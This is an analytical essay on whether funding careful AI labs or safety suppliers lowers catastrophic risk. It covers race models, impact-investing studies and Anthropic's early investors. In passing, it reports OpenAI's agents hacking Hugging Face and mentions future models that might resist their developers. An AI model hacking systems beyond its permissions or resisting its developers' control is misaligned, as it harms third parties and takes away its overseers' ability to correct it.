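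Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that beats the best human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable, with the share for safety fixed at 5%. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all of them. If they survive, the labs compete for a commercial prize, and finishing a year ahead of a rival multiplies a lab's odds of beating that rival by 2.5.

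Slowing down reduces the danger, because safety research has longer to catch up. Gan calculates how much danger each month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it:

hurdle = *N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*

*N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount the future, *κ* measures how much a head start helps, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The first term grows with *N* because each lab counts only its own fraction of the danger its speed creates. The second term exists because a lab that gets ahead takes part of the prize from its rivals. With three labs, the hurdle is 8.3% a month. It would be only 0.25% under a rule that bound all of them equally, because no lab could gain on another.

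| Labs in the model | Computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 75% |
| Four, racing | 95% (the maximum) | 81% |
| Three, one of which almost stops | 35% at the other two | 57% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

The probabilities are inputs to a scenario, not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the contest so that three labs would race at the assumed speed. In a version that starts from 25%, a common rule lowers the chance to about 4%. Comparisons between rows are more useful than the values themselves.

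Suppose two labs are racing and an investor can create a third. If the third lab keeps a promise to go slowly, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% to 57%. If it breaks the promise, the chance rises to 75%. But if the third lab would exist anyway and would race, an investor who turns it into a careful lab cuts the chance from 75% to 57%. The case for funding a careful lab therefore depends mostly on how far it replaces a racing lab instead of adding another lab, and on whether it will stay careful once it has the money.

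The difference between 53% and 57% is too small to rely on. In this version of the model, Gan divides a fixed amount of danger equally among the labs, so adding a lab automatically makes the others less dangerous and gives them less reason to slow down. In another version, where each lab adds its own danger, labs do not necessarily race harder as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

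Gan's results also bear on safety suppliers. In the model, if safety research became 25% more productive and labs didn't change their behavior, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But labs respond to the lower danger by racing harder, so the chance falls only to 66%. Across a range of such improvements, this response cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. The model therefore supports paying for better safety tools, though they reduce risk less than they would if labs didn't respond.

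*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide a budget between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, and the chance that the technology ends in disaster goes up. An investor who moves money from an existing lab to a new one creates a similar situation, because the total stays the same while the number of firms rises.

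Their model also has a critical number of firms. Below it, firms expect to gain from reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what human minds can. Above it, they expect to lose but race anyway. Dziuda explains in an article from the University of Chicago Harris School (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Giving every firm more money can make the outcome safer below the critical number, because firms spend some of the money on safety, but makes it more dangerous above that number. An investor who accepts this model and thinks the field is already crowded should be wary of funding any lab, even a careful one.

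*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that making the catastrophe worse does not slow the race to deploy. The catastrophe enters every player's payoff in the same way, so it cancels out when each one decides how soon to deploy, much as extinction cancels out of the ratio between two share prices.

One investor's money does slow the race in the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Two firms each choose how fast to develop their AI capability, at a speed between zero and one that they can change at any time. A safety threshold, which represents alignment research and society's preparations, advances at a steady speed *g*, below the firms' maximum. There is no risk while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. The further it goes beyond, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both firms'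 profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate *α* and shrinks with its rival's at rate *β*.

Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in a single number, the effective hazard, and compare it with two cutoffs:

| Effective hazard | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*) | Only racing |
| Between the cutoffs | Racing, or both keeping pace with safety |
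| Above (1 − *g*) × *α* | Keeping pace with safety, but not racing whatever happens |

The lower cutoff is the profit growth that the firms give up by slowing down together. The upper one is roughly what a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival doesn't. In one example, with *g* at 0.5, *α* at 2 and *β* at 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 and the effective hazard is 0.9. Both firms would be better off if they both slowed down. But a leader that slows down for a while against a rival that always races earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start, and this small difference is enough to keep the race going.

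In this middle zone the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other, so a careful leader could matter a great deal. If the rival will match a slowdown, the leader slows until the rival catches up, and both then keep pace with safety. A careful lab that lags far behind has no effect in this model, because the danger comes entirely from the firm in front. An investor who wants a careful lab to influence its rivals therefore has to pay for it to reach the frontier, which is the most expensive and dangerous part of the plan.

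In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms also know exactly how dangerous the technology is, which real managers and shareholders don't. If they believe the hazard is below the lower cutoff when it is above it, they will race when better-informed firms would slow down. Investors' beliefs about AI risk could matter here, even though the model has no investors.

Money can also help without funding another lab. Faster safety progress makes it easier for the two firms to keep pace with safety, though it never removes the possibility of a race. Openness also makes this easier, because a firm that can hide what its newest models can do until it deploys them can cheat and build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. With such secrecy, cooperation in the middle zone may survive only if firms deploy models soon enough after building them. An investor who gets a lab to disclose its internal capabilities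 sooner might therefore do more good than one who pays for extra safety staff.

The incentives are different for ordinary product failures. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice. Each accident costs the business money, and both the supplier and the businesses can pay for more safety training. Competition makes the businesses spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profits, because a firm with fewer accidents takes sales from the others. The supplier may spend too little, because the businesses keep part of the benefit.

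The chance to take customers from rivals pushes labs towards speed in Gan's model but businesses towards safety in Tsoy's, mainly because the models differ in who bears the harm from an accident. Tsoy's model supports part of Lightspeed's claim that safety sells, but it covers harms such as toxic or unqualified answers and expressly excludes catastrophic risks. It also has only one supplier of AI, so it can't show whether a careful new lab would force others to improve. It suggests that a supplier of safety tools will find eager customers among the businesses that suffer when a chatbot gives bad answers.

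### Can a careful lab raise everyone's standards?

People who fund safety-branded labs often argue that a careful company at the frontier improves its competitors. The company shows that a safety measure is affordable, customers and regulators start to expect it, and other labs copy it to avoid looking worse. If that happens, the benefit is much larger than the lab's market share alone would suggest.

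In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, if one company can convincingly commit to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. They find a similar benefit, in some circumstances, from a government project that puts safety before speed. A lab with venture investors may find it harder to make a convincing commitment than a government project would, because it owes its backers a return. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing, the company will not slow down alone.

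Gan finds that when one of several evenly matched labs holds back slightly, the others slow down only if the prize for winning is more than *N* × (*N* − 2) times what each surviving lab keeps regardless of who wins, where *N* is the number of labs. That threshold is 3 times with three labs and 8 times with four. A lab that expects to win a huge prize has more to lose from a disaster, so it slows down when its odds of winning improve. With a smaller prize, better odds lead the other labs to speed up. Even when the restrained lab almost stops and its rivals do slow down, the industry gets only 27% of the safety benefit that the same restraint would bring if it applied to every lab.

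Anthropic and OpenAI in 2023, and Google DeepMind in 2024, published policies that tied the release of their models to tests for dangerous capabilities, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026). That looks like a standard spreading from lab to lab. But *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, an opinion article in The Business Times, says that nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds for caution and then moved them as competition increased. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there is limited evidence about whether these work in the long run.

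Events in September 2026 are better evidence for a leader's influence. Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support, as Fudenberg and Koh describe. On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results.

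Amodei's essay may have helped bring this about, but so may government pressure and the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents two months earlier. Bueno de Mesquita points out in the Harris School article that rival firms may also want common rules out of self-interest, because those rules relieve the pressure to cut corners. The accord has no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan concludes that it would not slow the race at all, though its audits could reduce the danger if they led labs to spend more on safety.

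A careful leader can probably spread measures that are cheap, visible and useful to customers, such as testing models before release. Persuading rivals to give up months of progress matters most in the race models, but it is much harder. To do it, a lab must be at or near the front, be observable by rivals, and be able to bind itself to a slower pace even against its shareholders' wishes. Its entry must also not have sped up rivals more than its example later slows them down. Copying can spread recklessness too, as it seemed to in the race game run by Fernández Domingos and Han.

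### A simulation with funders in it

The race models treat each lab as a single decision-maker with no owners. Dave and colleagues built a simulation that includes investors. It has six AI developers, an organisation that runs benchmarks (standard tests of AI models), a regulator, a media outlet and 51 groups of customers. Venture capital, corporate, government and foundation funders divide fixed pools of money among the developers. In one version, language models play the institutions and make a decision for each of 40 simulated months, while in another, simple rules replace the language models.

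In this model, funders look at test scores, market share, news coverage and past accidents. Developers split their budgets between research, safety and product work, and more spending on safety makes accidents less likely. Compared with what customers need, the tests give too much weight to reasoning and coding and, late in a run, too little to safety. So funders who follow the scores unintentionally encourage developers to neglect things that matter to their customers.

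Dave and colleagues used the simulation to compare public tests with tests whose questions and scoring weights stay secret. Secret tests narrowed the gap between a model's scores and its customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks and widened it on a few. The researchers didn't simulate removing a funder or changing its views, so the results can't show how much one investor's choice matters. They describe the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses, not predictions. They rely on the rule-based version for statistical patterns because they ran the language-model version fewer times.

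The fixed pools would also make the model a poor test of whether other investors replace the money one withholds. When a real investor turns down a lab, others can bring in money they would have spent outside AI, but the simulated funders can only reallocate the money they already have. The simulated funders also don't weigh the chance of a catastrophe that no accident report has yet recorded, so a foundation worried about extinction and a venture fund that dismisses that risk would react to the same news in much the same way.

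## What impact funds in other fields changed

Impact funds promise a social or environmental benefit as well as a financial return, and for decades they have backed clean energy, small businesses in poor areas and similar causes. Their records can help test the models' prediction that money invested for social reasons changes little when other investors would have supplied it anyway. The studies of these funds compare investments that people chose to make, so they can't fully separate a fund's effect on its investments from how it selected them, and none covers AI safety.

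### The return that investors gave up

*Impact investing* (Barber, Morse and Yasuda, 2021) compared 159 impact funds with 4,500 ordinary venture and growth funds raised between 1995 and 2014. To count as an impact fund, a fund had to explicitly state both a social and a financial goal. Among funds with known returns, the impact funds earned an average of 3.7% a year and the others 11.6%.

Part of this 7.9-percentage-point gap comes from timing. In the late 1990s, when there were few impact funds, 22 ordinary funds earned more than 100% a year. The median returns were much closer, at 6.4% for impact funds and 7.4% for ordinary funds. After allowing for each fund's size, year, industry and region, Barber and colleagues estimated the gap at 4.7 points, though it could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 9. They prefer to rank each fund against others raised in the same year and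 region. By that measure, the typical impact fund did worse than 72% of its peers.

Low returns could be bad luck, so Barber and colleagues also estimated what investors were willing to give up in advance. They predicted each fund's return from facts that investors could have known at the time, mainly how the same manager's earlier funds had done. They then looked at about 24,000 decisions to invest and estimated how strongly a higher expected return and an impact goal each attracted investors:

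return given up = pull of an impact goal ÷ pull of one extra percentage point of expected return

Investors in impact funds gave up an estimated 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points of return a year, depending on the method. The estimates treat an investor as giving up three points if an impact goal attracts them as much as three extra points of return would. Over ten years, money growing at 12% a year roughly triples, while money growing at 9% reaches about 2.4 times the original sum.

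The predicted returns are only a rough estimate of what investors expected. Errors in them would make investors seem to care less about returns than they did, which would exaggerate the returns they gave up. Barber and colleagues correct for this by pulling extreme predictions towards the average, but they can't observe the expectations themselves. Still, the result fits Zhang's experiment, in which impact investors also seemed to accept lower returns for a mission.

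Some kinds of investor gave up much more return than others. Development organisations and foundations, which have a mission of their own, accepted returns 3.4 to 6.2 percentage points lower. Banks, insurers and public pension funds also accepted lower returns, some of them probably to satisfy regulators or politicians. Investors under laws that discourage investing for non-financial reasons, such as the American law on company pension plans, gave up less. An AI safety fund that expects below-market returns should therefore probably approach foundations before company pension plans.

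How much return investors gave up also depended on the fund's cause, though the samples are small. They gave up the most for funds that aimed to help the environment, reduce poverty or support women and minorities, and little or nothing for funds focused on small businesses, health or education. Barber and colleagues suggest that people give up more for a goal that looks like a public good than for one that could be profitable. If this is true of AI, Lightspeed's argument that safety sells may attract ordinary investors while making mission-driven ones less willing to accept a lower return.

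### Would other investors have funded the same companies?

Investors can give up returns without changing which companies get money. Cole, Jeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Impact Investors Do Differently?*, found that impact investors were more likely than ordinary ones to back companies in disadvantaged areas and new industries, and were more patient and more tolerant of risk. But they found only limited support for the claim that impact investors fund companies others would not.

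According to Jason Rittenberg of SSTI, an American organisation that promotes technology-based economic development, the study covers 277 impact investors and compares 6,066 companies that they backed with 204,640 that had only ordinary investors. Companies with only impact investors were about 40% less likely to be sold or listed on a stock exchange, and those that managed it took 16 months longer. Companies with both kinds of investor were sold or listed as often as those with only ordinary investors, but also took longer.

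Cole and colleagues tested additionality, meaning whether impact investors funded companies that could not have raised the money without them. About 60% of the rounds with an impact investor also had an ordinary one, which they took as a sign that the company could have raised the money anyway. Only 7% of impact investors never shared a round with an ordinary one. Including some that shared rounds but invested differently from ordinary firms brought the share that seemed to add something to about 12%. The study also found no significant change in where ordinary investors invested after a past impact partner raised a new fund.

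Rittenberg objects that an impact investor may be the reason the others joined, because it could have led the round or persuaded a hesitant firm that the company was worth backing. The test would then count that investor as replaceable even though the round would have failed without it. He also points out that the check on ordinary investors measured only whether they moved into poorer or less crowded places, so it would miss a move into a new industry. The 12% is therefore a weak estimate of how many impact investors make a difference. It is also a share of investors, so it doesn't show how much of their money others would have supplied.

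Development finance institutions, which governments back to support economic growth, offer a larger test. *Do Development Financial Institutions Create Impact through Venture Capital Investments?* (Andonov, Li and Smeets, 2025) covers 344 of them and 33,106 venture deals they helped finance between 1995 and 2021. These institutions take part in about one in six venture deals, usually as limited partners.

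Many development institutions say they exist to fund companies that private investors neglect. Yet they were less likely than ordinary investors to back early-stage companies or new fund managers, and they did not favour high-technology industries. They did give more money to fund managers from underrepresented groups. The companies they backed went on to attract more money from other development institutions but less from ordinary venture investors.

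Andonov and colleagues also matched these companies with similar ones that had ordinary investors and compared how both groups changed after the investment. The two groups grew at about the same rate, and the companies with development money did not become more inventive or improve on measures of sustainability. In developing countries, the institutions did put more money into fields with wide social benefits, such as clean technology, and the funds they backed were more open about their performance.

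The results seem to have depended partly on who made the investment decisions. Institutions attached to banks were less willing to back new managers and young companies, perhaps because bankers are used to limiting losses. Institutions that invested directly in companies chose more early-stage and high-technology firms, and those firms attracted more commercial money afterwards. Andonov and colleagues warn that they can't firmly establish cause and effect, because many factors missing from their data affect which funds and companies get money. Still, the pattern suggests that if a foundation funds AI safety through an ordinary venture fund, the fund's managers may make the investments they would have made anyway.

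### Pay and hiring inside the companies

The best evidence that something different happens inside companies with impact investors concerns workers. In *Impact Investing and Worker Outcomes* (2023), Lerner, Lithell and Phillips used confidential US Census records on 700 companies with impact investors, 2,000 with ordinary venture investors and 4,600 with neither. They matched the companies by industry, size, growth and age, then followed them and their workers for four years before and after the investment.

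After investment, employment rose by roughly 20% at companies with impact investors and by more than 25% at companies with venture investors, compared with similar companies that had neither. Some of the difference between the two may reflect the size of the investment, since first rounds averaged $2.8 million with an impact investor and $5.4 million with only venture investors.

The two kinds of company distributed pay rises differently. The table shows how much more existing workers' pay rose than it did at the companies without funding.

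| Workers | Impact investors | Venture investors |
|---|---|---|
| All existing workers | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| The three highest earners | 3.0% | 6.7% |
| Everyone else | 3.1% | 3.2% |

Ordinary workers did about equally well under impact and venture investors, so almost all of the difference came from the top earners. The pay of Black and Hispanic workers grew more slowly than their colleagues', by 1.0% at companies with impact investors and 2.2% at those with venture investors. Black and Hispanic workers made up 27% of new hires at companies with impact investors, compared with 19% at those with venture investors.

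Lerner and colleagues don't claim that the investors caused any of this. An impact fund may pick companies that already planned to hire and pay in this way. They argue that even then the results count against "impact washing", in which funds advertise a social purpose that doesn't affect what they do. That is reasonable, but it supports only the claim that the funds choose companies sincerely. Someone who invests in an AI lab because it is already careful may be just as sincere without changing how the lab behaves.

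Pay and hiring are also unusually easy to check, because an investor can compare this year's payroll with last year's. AI labs have no such record for safety, and Ren and colleagues found that tests presented as measures of safety may mostly track how capable a model is. An investor would have a better chance of enforcing a promise to give outside testers a month with each model before release than a promise to "prioritise safety".

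### What polluting companies do when capital gets dearer

Some investors hope to improve harmful companies by making it more expensive for them to raise money. *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2026) found that higher financing costs made polluting companies dirtier, while lower financing costs barely changed clean ones.

They used greenhouse gas data from 2002 to 2020. Each year they sorted companies into five groups by emissions per dollar of revenue and called the highest group brown and the lowest green. The average brown company emitted 261 times as much per dollar as the average green one. In one of their examples, the insurer Travelers emitted about 33,000 tons in 2021, while the building materials supplier Martin Marietta emitted 5.1 million. Even if Travelers cut its emissions to zero, the reduction would equal less than 1% of Martin Marietta's emissions.

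The explanation for the brown companies' behaviour is that cleaner production usually costs a lot at the start and pays off slowly. Hartzmark and Shue value a project that pays out forever with a standard formula:

value = next year's cash ÷ (cost of capital − growth rate of the cash)

Suppose a cement maker can keep its old kilns and earn $10 million every year, or install cleaner ones and earn $6 million next year and 4% more each year after that. If its cost of capital is 10%, both options are worth $100 million. At 12%, the old kilns are worth $83 million and the new ones $75 million, so the company keeps the old ones. In a similar case in late 2023, the wind developer Ørsted cancelled two large projects off New Jersey, and the head of its American business blamed the rising cost of capital.

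In a December 2023 draft, Hartzmark and Shue estimated that a brown company emits 6.3 more tons per $1 million of revenue after its cost of capital rises by one percentage point. After a serious financial shock, such as trouble paying interest, the increase was 25 to 50 tons. They also measured financial shocks by the share returns of other companies in the same industry, because one company's pollution choices shouldn't affect its competitors' share prices much. The pattern held and was stronger after five years than after one.

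These increases are small compared with what brown companies already emit. The average green company emits about 5 tons per $1 million of revenue and the average brown one about 1,300, so an increase of 6.3 tons adds about 0.5% to the brown company's emissions. If investors who refuse to hold the shares raise the cost of capital by 0.44 basis points, as Berk and van Binsbergen estimated, the increase would be about 0.03 tons. Hartzmark and Shue cite other research in which managers of brown companies thought their cost of capital had risen by 2.6 percentage points relative to that of green companies between 2016 and 2021. That would imply an increase of about 16 tons, or a little over 1%.

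In an October 2024 draft, Hartzmark and Shue add that this effect doesn't make the whole strategy counterproductive. They measure emissions per dollar of revenue, but a company that can't raise money also shrinks. If capital becomes expensive enough, its total emissions fall even as its emissions per dollar rise. Investors could also outweigh the effect by offering cheaper capital to companies that cut their emissions, though in practice they have mostly rewarded large percentage cuts by companies that were already clean.

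### Would a lab short of money cut safety first?

By the same reasoning, an AI lab short of money would probably protect the work that earns money soonest. This is an inference from how polluting companies behave, and nobody seems to have tested it on labs. Research that makes a chatbot more helpful, such as better use of human feedback, would probably survive because it brings in customers. Work on controlling a future model that might resist its developers would be easier to cut, since it may not earn money for years and much of the benefit goes to people outside the company.

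Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year, 6% of it on safety, and then loses $3 billion of funding. If it also halves safety's share of the budget to 3%, safety spending falls from $600 million to $210 million, a drop of 65%. Spending on everything else falls by 28%. An investor who refused to fund the lab would have made it less careful, but also slower. Somebody who worries about catastrophe cares about the total danger, just as somebody who worries about the climate cares about total emissions, and the total danger could rise or fall. If rivals take over the customers and computing power that the lab gives up, the industry as a whole may not slow down.

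A lab also can't save more by cutting safety than it spends on it. A lab that spends 6% of its budget on safety can't cover a 30% shortfall that way, and it might keep the team to reassure customers or regulators. The inference that a funding shortfall would lead a lab to cut safety is strongest for measures that take time, such as holding back a finished model for another two months of testing. A lab that needs revenue to pay next month's computing bill would find the delay very hard to accept.

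### From small funds to giant labs

The impact funds that Barber and colleagues studied averaged about $130 million. If the funds of unknown size were about as large as the rest, all 159 together raised about $20 billion over two decades, less than a quarter of what Anthropic raised in the first nine months of 2026. An ordinary investor could easily replace one impact fund's investment, but few investors can put in $10 billion.

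In principle this makes the largest backers of a frontier lab harder to replace than any fund in these studies, and gives them more power to set conditions. But these backers are mostly chip makers, cloud companies, hedge funds and state investors, which invest for different reasons than an impact fund does. Of the investors studied, the development institutions resemble them most, because governments back them and some are very large. They were more cautious than private investors and no better at changing companies. During a boom, even a very large investor may be easy to replace.

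The findings apply better to young safety suppliers, which raise sums that impact funds can afford and work in a new industry, the kind impact investors tend to enter early. Goodfire's $150 million round was larger than the average impact fund, so an average-sized fund would have to invest earlier, when a company needs a few million dollars and may have no other source of funding.

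## Anthropic's first backers and those who declined

Money from investors worried about AI risk should matter most in a company's first rounds, before many others want to invest. The clearest case is Anthropic, which raised $704 million in its first two rounds in 2021 and 2022. Much of it came from people who worried that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. At least one person with the same worry was invited to invest and declined.

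### The first two rounds

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in December 2020 after long disputes with its leaders. On May 28, 2021, Anthropic (2021) announced a $124 million Series A round led by Jaan Tallinn. It named no venture firms among the investors. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who was already funding AI safety research through his grantmaking organisation, Open Philanthropy, took part, as did Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and a nonprofit called the Center for Emerging Risk Research.

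The published valuations differ. *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025), a report in the Estonian newspaper Äripäev, gives $623 million. Singh's *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains* gives $461 million, citing the Wall Street Journal. The figures would roughly agree if only the higher one includes the $124 million of new money, since adding that to $461 million gives $585 million. Either way, the first investors bought about a fifth of the company.

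Not all of Anthropic's first backers were acting on fears about AI. In Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025), Schmidt says he had essentially no data, so he decided based on the people. He expected "a very interesting research lab". Tallinn's investment fits the definition of belief-driven much better. He describes his policy as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety, which would make little sense for someone who thought AI was harmless.

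Anthropic announced a much larger second round of $580 million on April 29, 2022, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022). Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the round, and his colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh took part, as did Tallinn. Anthropic had about 40 employees at the time. FTX supplied a reported $500 million, or 86% of the round, for a 13.56% stake.

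Bankman-Fried was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI as a major danger. Amodei told Big Technology that Bankman-Fried was optimistic about AI's abilities and interested in safety, but showed enough red flags that Anthropic kept him off the board and gave him non-voting shares. So the largest early investment from anyone who professed to care about AI safety came with no formal say in how Anthropic handled it. The terms also suggest that Anthropic had other options, because otherwise it would have struggled to take most of a round from one investor and refuse him a vote. But Bankman-Fried may not have cared much about voting.

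### Who ended up with FTX's shares

FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the managers of its bankruptcy estate had to sell its assets to repay customers and other creditors. By early 2024, FTX's stake in Anthropic had shrunk to about 7.8%, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute, because Anthropic had issued new shares to later investors.

The estate sold most of the shares for $884 million that March. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* reports that the largest buyer, at nearly $500 million, was a company linked to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investor. The trading firm Jane Street bought nearly $100 million. crypto.news' *FTX sells remaining Anthropic shares for $452m* reports that the estate sold the remaining 15 million shares about two months later for $452 million, and that the fund manager G Squared bought the most.

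The two sales brought in about $1.34 billion, 2.7 times what FTX had paid. If the estate held 7.8% of the company, Anthropic was worth about $17 billion at that price, close to its valuation of roughly $18 billion in the previous funding round. Anthropic received none of the money because the buyers bought existing shares from the estate. The estate needed cash, and its shares went mostly to investors with no particular reputation for worrying about AI.

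A few of the shares did go to buyers with a social purpose. According to ImpactAlpha's *Impact investments in Anthropic's AI*, the Ford Foundation invested $5 million, Omidyar Network $1.5 million, and the Nathan Cummings Foundation $1 million. Together they bought just under 250,000 shares. ImpactAlpha later put the total at $5 million, but 250,000 shares at the estate's price of $30 come to $7.5 million, which matches the earlier report. At that price, they owned about 0.04% of Anthropic.

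Omidyar Network (2024) said its investment in Anthropic reflected its commitment to "the safe and responsible development of generative AI". After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and then took him back, Mike Kubzansky, who runs Omidyar, called a contact at Anthropic and asked whether the company would like a shareholder who cared about its social effects as well as the returns. Leaders at Ford and Omidyar argued in *Philanthropy leaders recommend investments in Anthropic responsible AI* (2024) that Anthropic's work fitted their missions.

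The shares carried no voting or other governance rights. In ImpactAlpha's *How impact investments in Anthropic can strengthen responsible innovation in tech*, Lyel Resner and Wilneida Negrón hope the foundations can still educate the company about matters such as labour rights. They also argue that investors should act early because technology companies become harder to influence as they mature. By that standard the foundations were late, since Amazon had already agreed to invest up to $4 billion.

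Omidyar and Nathan Cummings still defended the investment in 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the American military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Kubzansky called the refusal "our investment thesis in action" in ImpactAlpha's *In a dangerous world, impact investors look for the alpha*. The refusal supports his judgement of the company, but Anthropic would probably have done the same if a hedge fund had bought those shares.

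### Wei Dai's refusal

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, was invited to invest in Anthropic's first round. He recalls a valuation of $1 billion, higher than either published figure. He declined because he thought investing would add to the risk of human extinction.

Dai didn't want to signal that starting another AI lab was a good idea, or that he trusted Anthropic's leaders to be careful enough. The company had invited several people known for worrying about AI, and he suspected that it wanted their implied endorsement. He also feared that owning shares would bias him in Anthropic's favour, in what he thought and what he was willing to say. These concerns mattered more to him than the money itself.

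Dai considered a more charitable explanation, that Anthropic wanted cautious shareholders who would hold it to account, but the terms, as he remembers them, counted against this. Small investors would have put money into a special-purpose vehicle, a company that pools many people's money into one shareholding. Its manager, who was not known for worrying about extinction, would have held the votes. Anthropic told Dai that such arrangements are common among startups. He accepts this but points out that some vehicles let each investor direct a share of the votes.

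The evidence for Dai's motive is his own account, which he first gave publicly in 2023, two years after the round. Asked for older proof, he said that he had formed his view of Amodei from a private document and thought it would be rude to discuss it in public any earlier. His explanation is plausible, and his refusal to invest turned out to be very expensive. If he had invested $100,000 at a $1 billion valuation and later rounds had shrunk his stake by four-fifths, he would have had about $30 million at the price of Anthropic's stock-market listing. Nobody could have counted on that in 2021, so he knowingly gave up much less.

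The refusal is a clearer example of a belief changing an investment than Tallinn's decision to invest. Many people with no views on AI risk might have backed a group of famous researchers, but few would have declined for fear of contributing to extinction. The refusal probably made almost no difference to Anthropic's funding, since the round went ahead anyway.

### Did the early backing matter?

People often ask Tallinn why he invests in a technology he fears. He thinks critics usually assume, wrongly, that AI would develop much more slowly without his money. In his view, well-known AI founders have no trouble raising funds, so if he had declined, venture capitalists would most likely have funded Anthropic from the start. He thinks it would have raised about as much, perhaps at a better valuation. He believes the founders chose investors like him because they didn't want venture capitalists'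 desire for profit to heavily influence their early strategy.

Other defenders make a similar case about people like Dai. One argued that a worried person could invest while publicly saying it was not an endorsement, because the sums were trivial next to the rest of the funding and almost no other investor would take notice.

Critics reply that this describes Anthropic after it became famous. Few investors were competing for its shares in 2021, so each one mattered more. They also argue that much of Anthropic's early talent joined because people concerned about safety seemed to approve of it, and that this approval accounts for a large part of the company's current value. If so, a small cheque from a trusted person was worth far more to Anthropic than its face value, and the same amount from an ordinary venture firm would not have been an equivalent replacement.

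The critics also doubt that an investor can take the shares and stay independent. They expect a lab to leave shareholders who publicly criticise it out of later rounds. Someone whose fortune depends on one lab would lose money by supporting rules that hurt it, which is similar to Dai's worry about becoming biased.

One critic thinks people worried about AI should have agreed not to help another company build advanced AI. The critic admits that this would have alienated Anthropic's founders, and that the people who refused would have given up influence and financial gains. The plan would have failed if venture firms had funded Anthropic instead, so it depends on Tallinn being wrong that they would do so.

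Tallinn concedes that naming investors who shared the founders' concerns plausibly helped with recruiting at first, though he isn't sure. He agrees that investing can look like approval, and says this gave him pause at the time. He also accepts that not knowing whether an investment does good or harm is a real problem, one he and others regularly face when deciding on safety grants. Still, he doesn't find it obvious that the world would be better if he had declined to invest.

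Nobody seems to have surveyed Anthropic's first employees about whether its investors influenced their decision to join. One who joined in 2021 has said that the company seemed an extraordinarily good way to help AI go well for humanity, without mentioning who had funded it. But Anthropic was small and depended on having some of the best researchers in the field, so even a few people joining because of the investors' endorsement could have mattered. If a quarter of its 40 employees in April 2022 had joined partly for that reason, that would be ten people.

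### Would venture capitalists have paid?

Market conditions in 2021 support Tallinn's view. Venture investment was booming, and firms were funding other people who had left OpenAI. Covariant, which makes software for warehouse robots, raised $80 million in July 2021 in a round led by Index Ventures. Adept, co-founded by David Luan, OpenAI's former head of engineering, announced $65 million from venture firms in April 2022.

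Venture capital could probably have funded Anthropic in 2021, but the company might have started with less money. Covariant was already selling a product, whereas Amodei said Anthropic expected to concentrate on research. *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism* (Waters and Kruppa, 2021) described Anthropic's $124 million as a record. The billion-dollar rounds for other former OpenAI leaders, such as those of Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, came after ChatGPT had changed what investors would pay, so they are weak evidence about 2021.

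Reports on how venture firms treated Anthropic are less favourable to Tallinn. Newcomer's *The Story of Anthropic's Cap Table* reports that venture firms passed on the company "for years" because they feared its unusual structure and its focus on safety over commercial products. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO is a win for venture*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal article, says that some established firms balked at how much capital the business needed. When Menlo Ventures first invested in early 2023, Anthropic was too young for the firm's growth fund and too expensive for its venture fund, so Menlo invested only a small amount. Because other firms hesitated, Sol Bier, who ran a tiny fund of friends' and family's money, was able to raise $50 million and join the Series C round.

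Much of this hesitation came when Anthropic was seeking a valuation of several billion dollars. A firm that thought it overpriced at $4 billion might have liked it at $500 million. Some firms may also never have had the chance to invest in 2021, if Tallinn is right that the founders wanted to limit the influence of venture capital. Semafor's *AI industry’s tight-knit leadership class reinforced* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs the rival lab Google DeepMind, was also an early investor, so at least one well-informed person outside Tallinn's circle wanted a stake.

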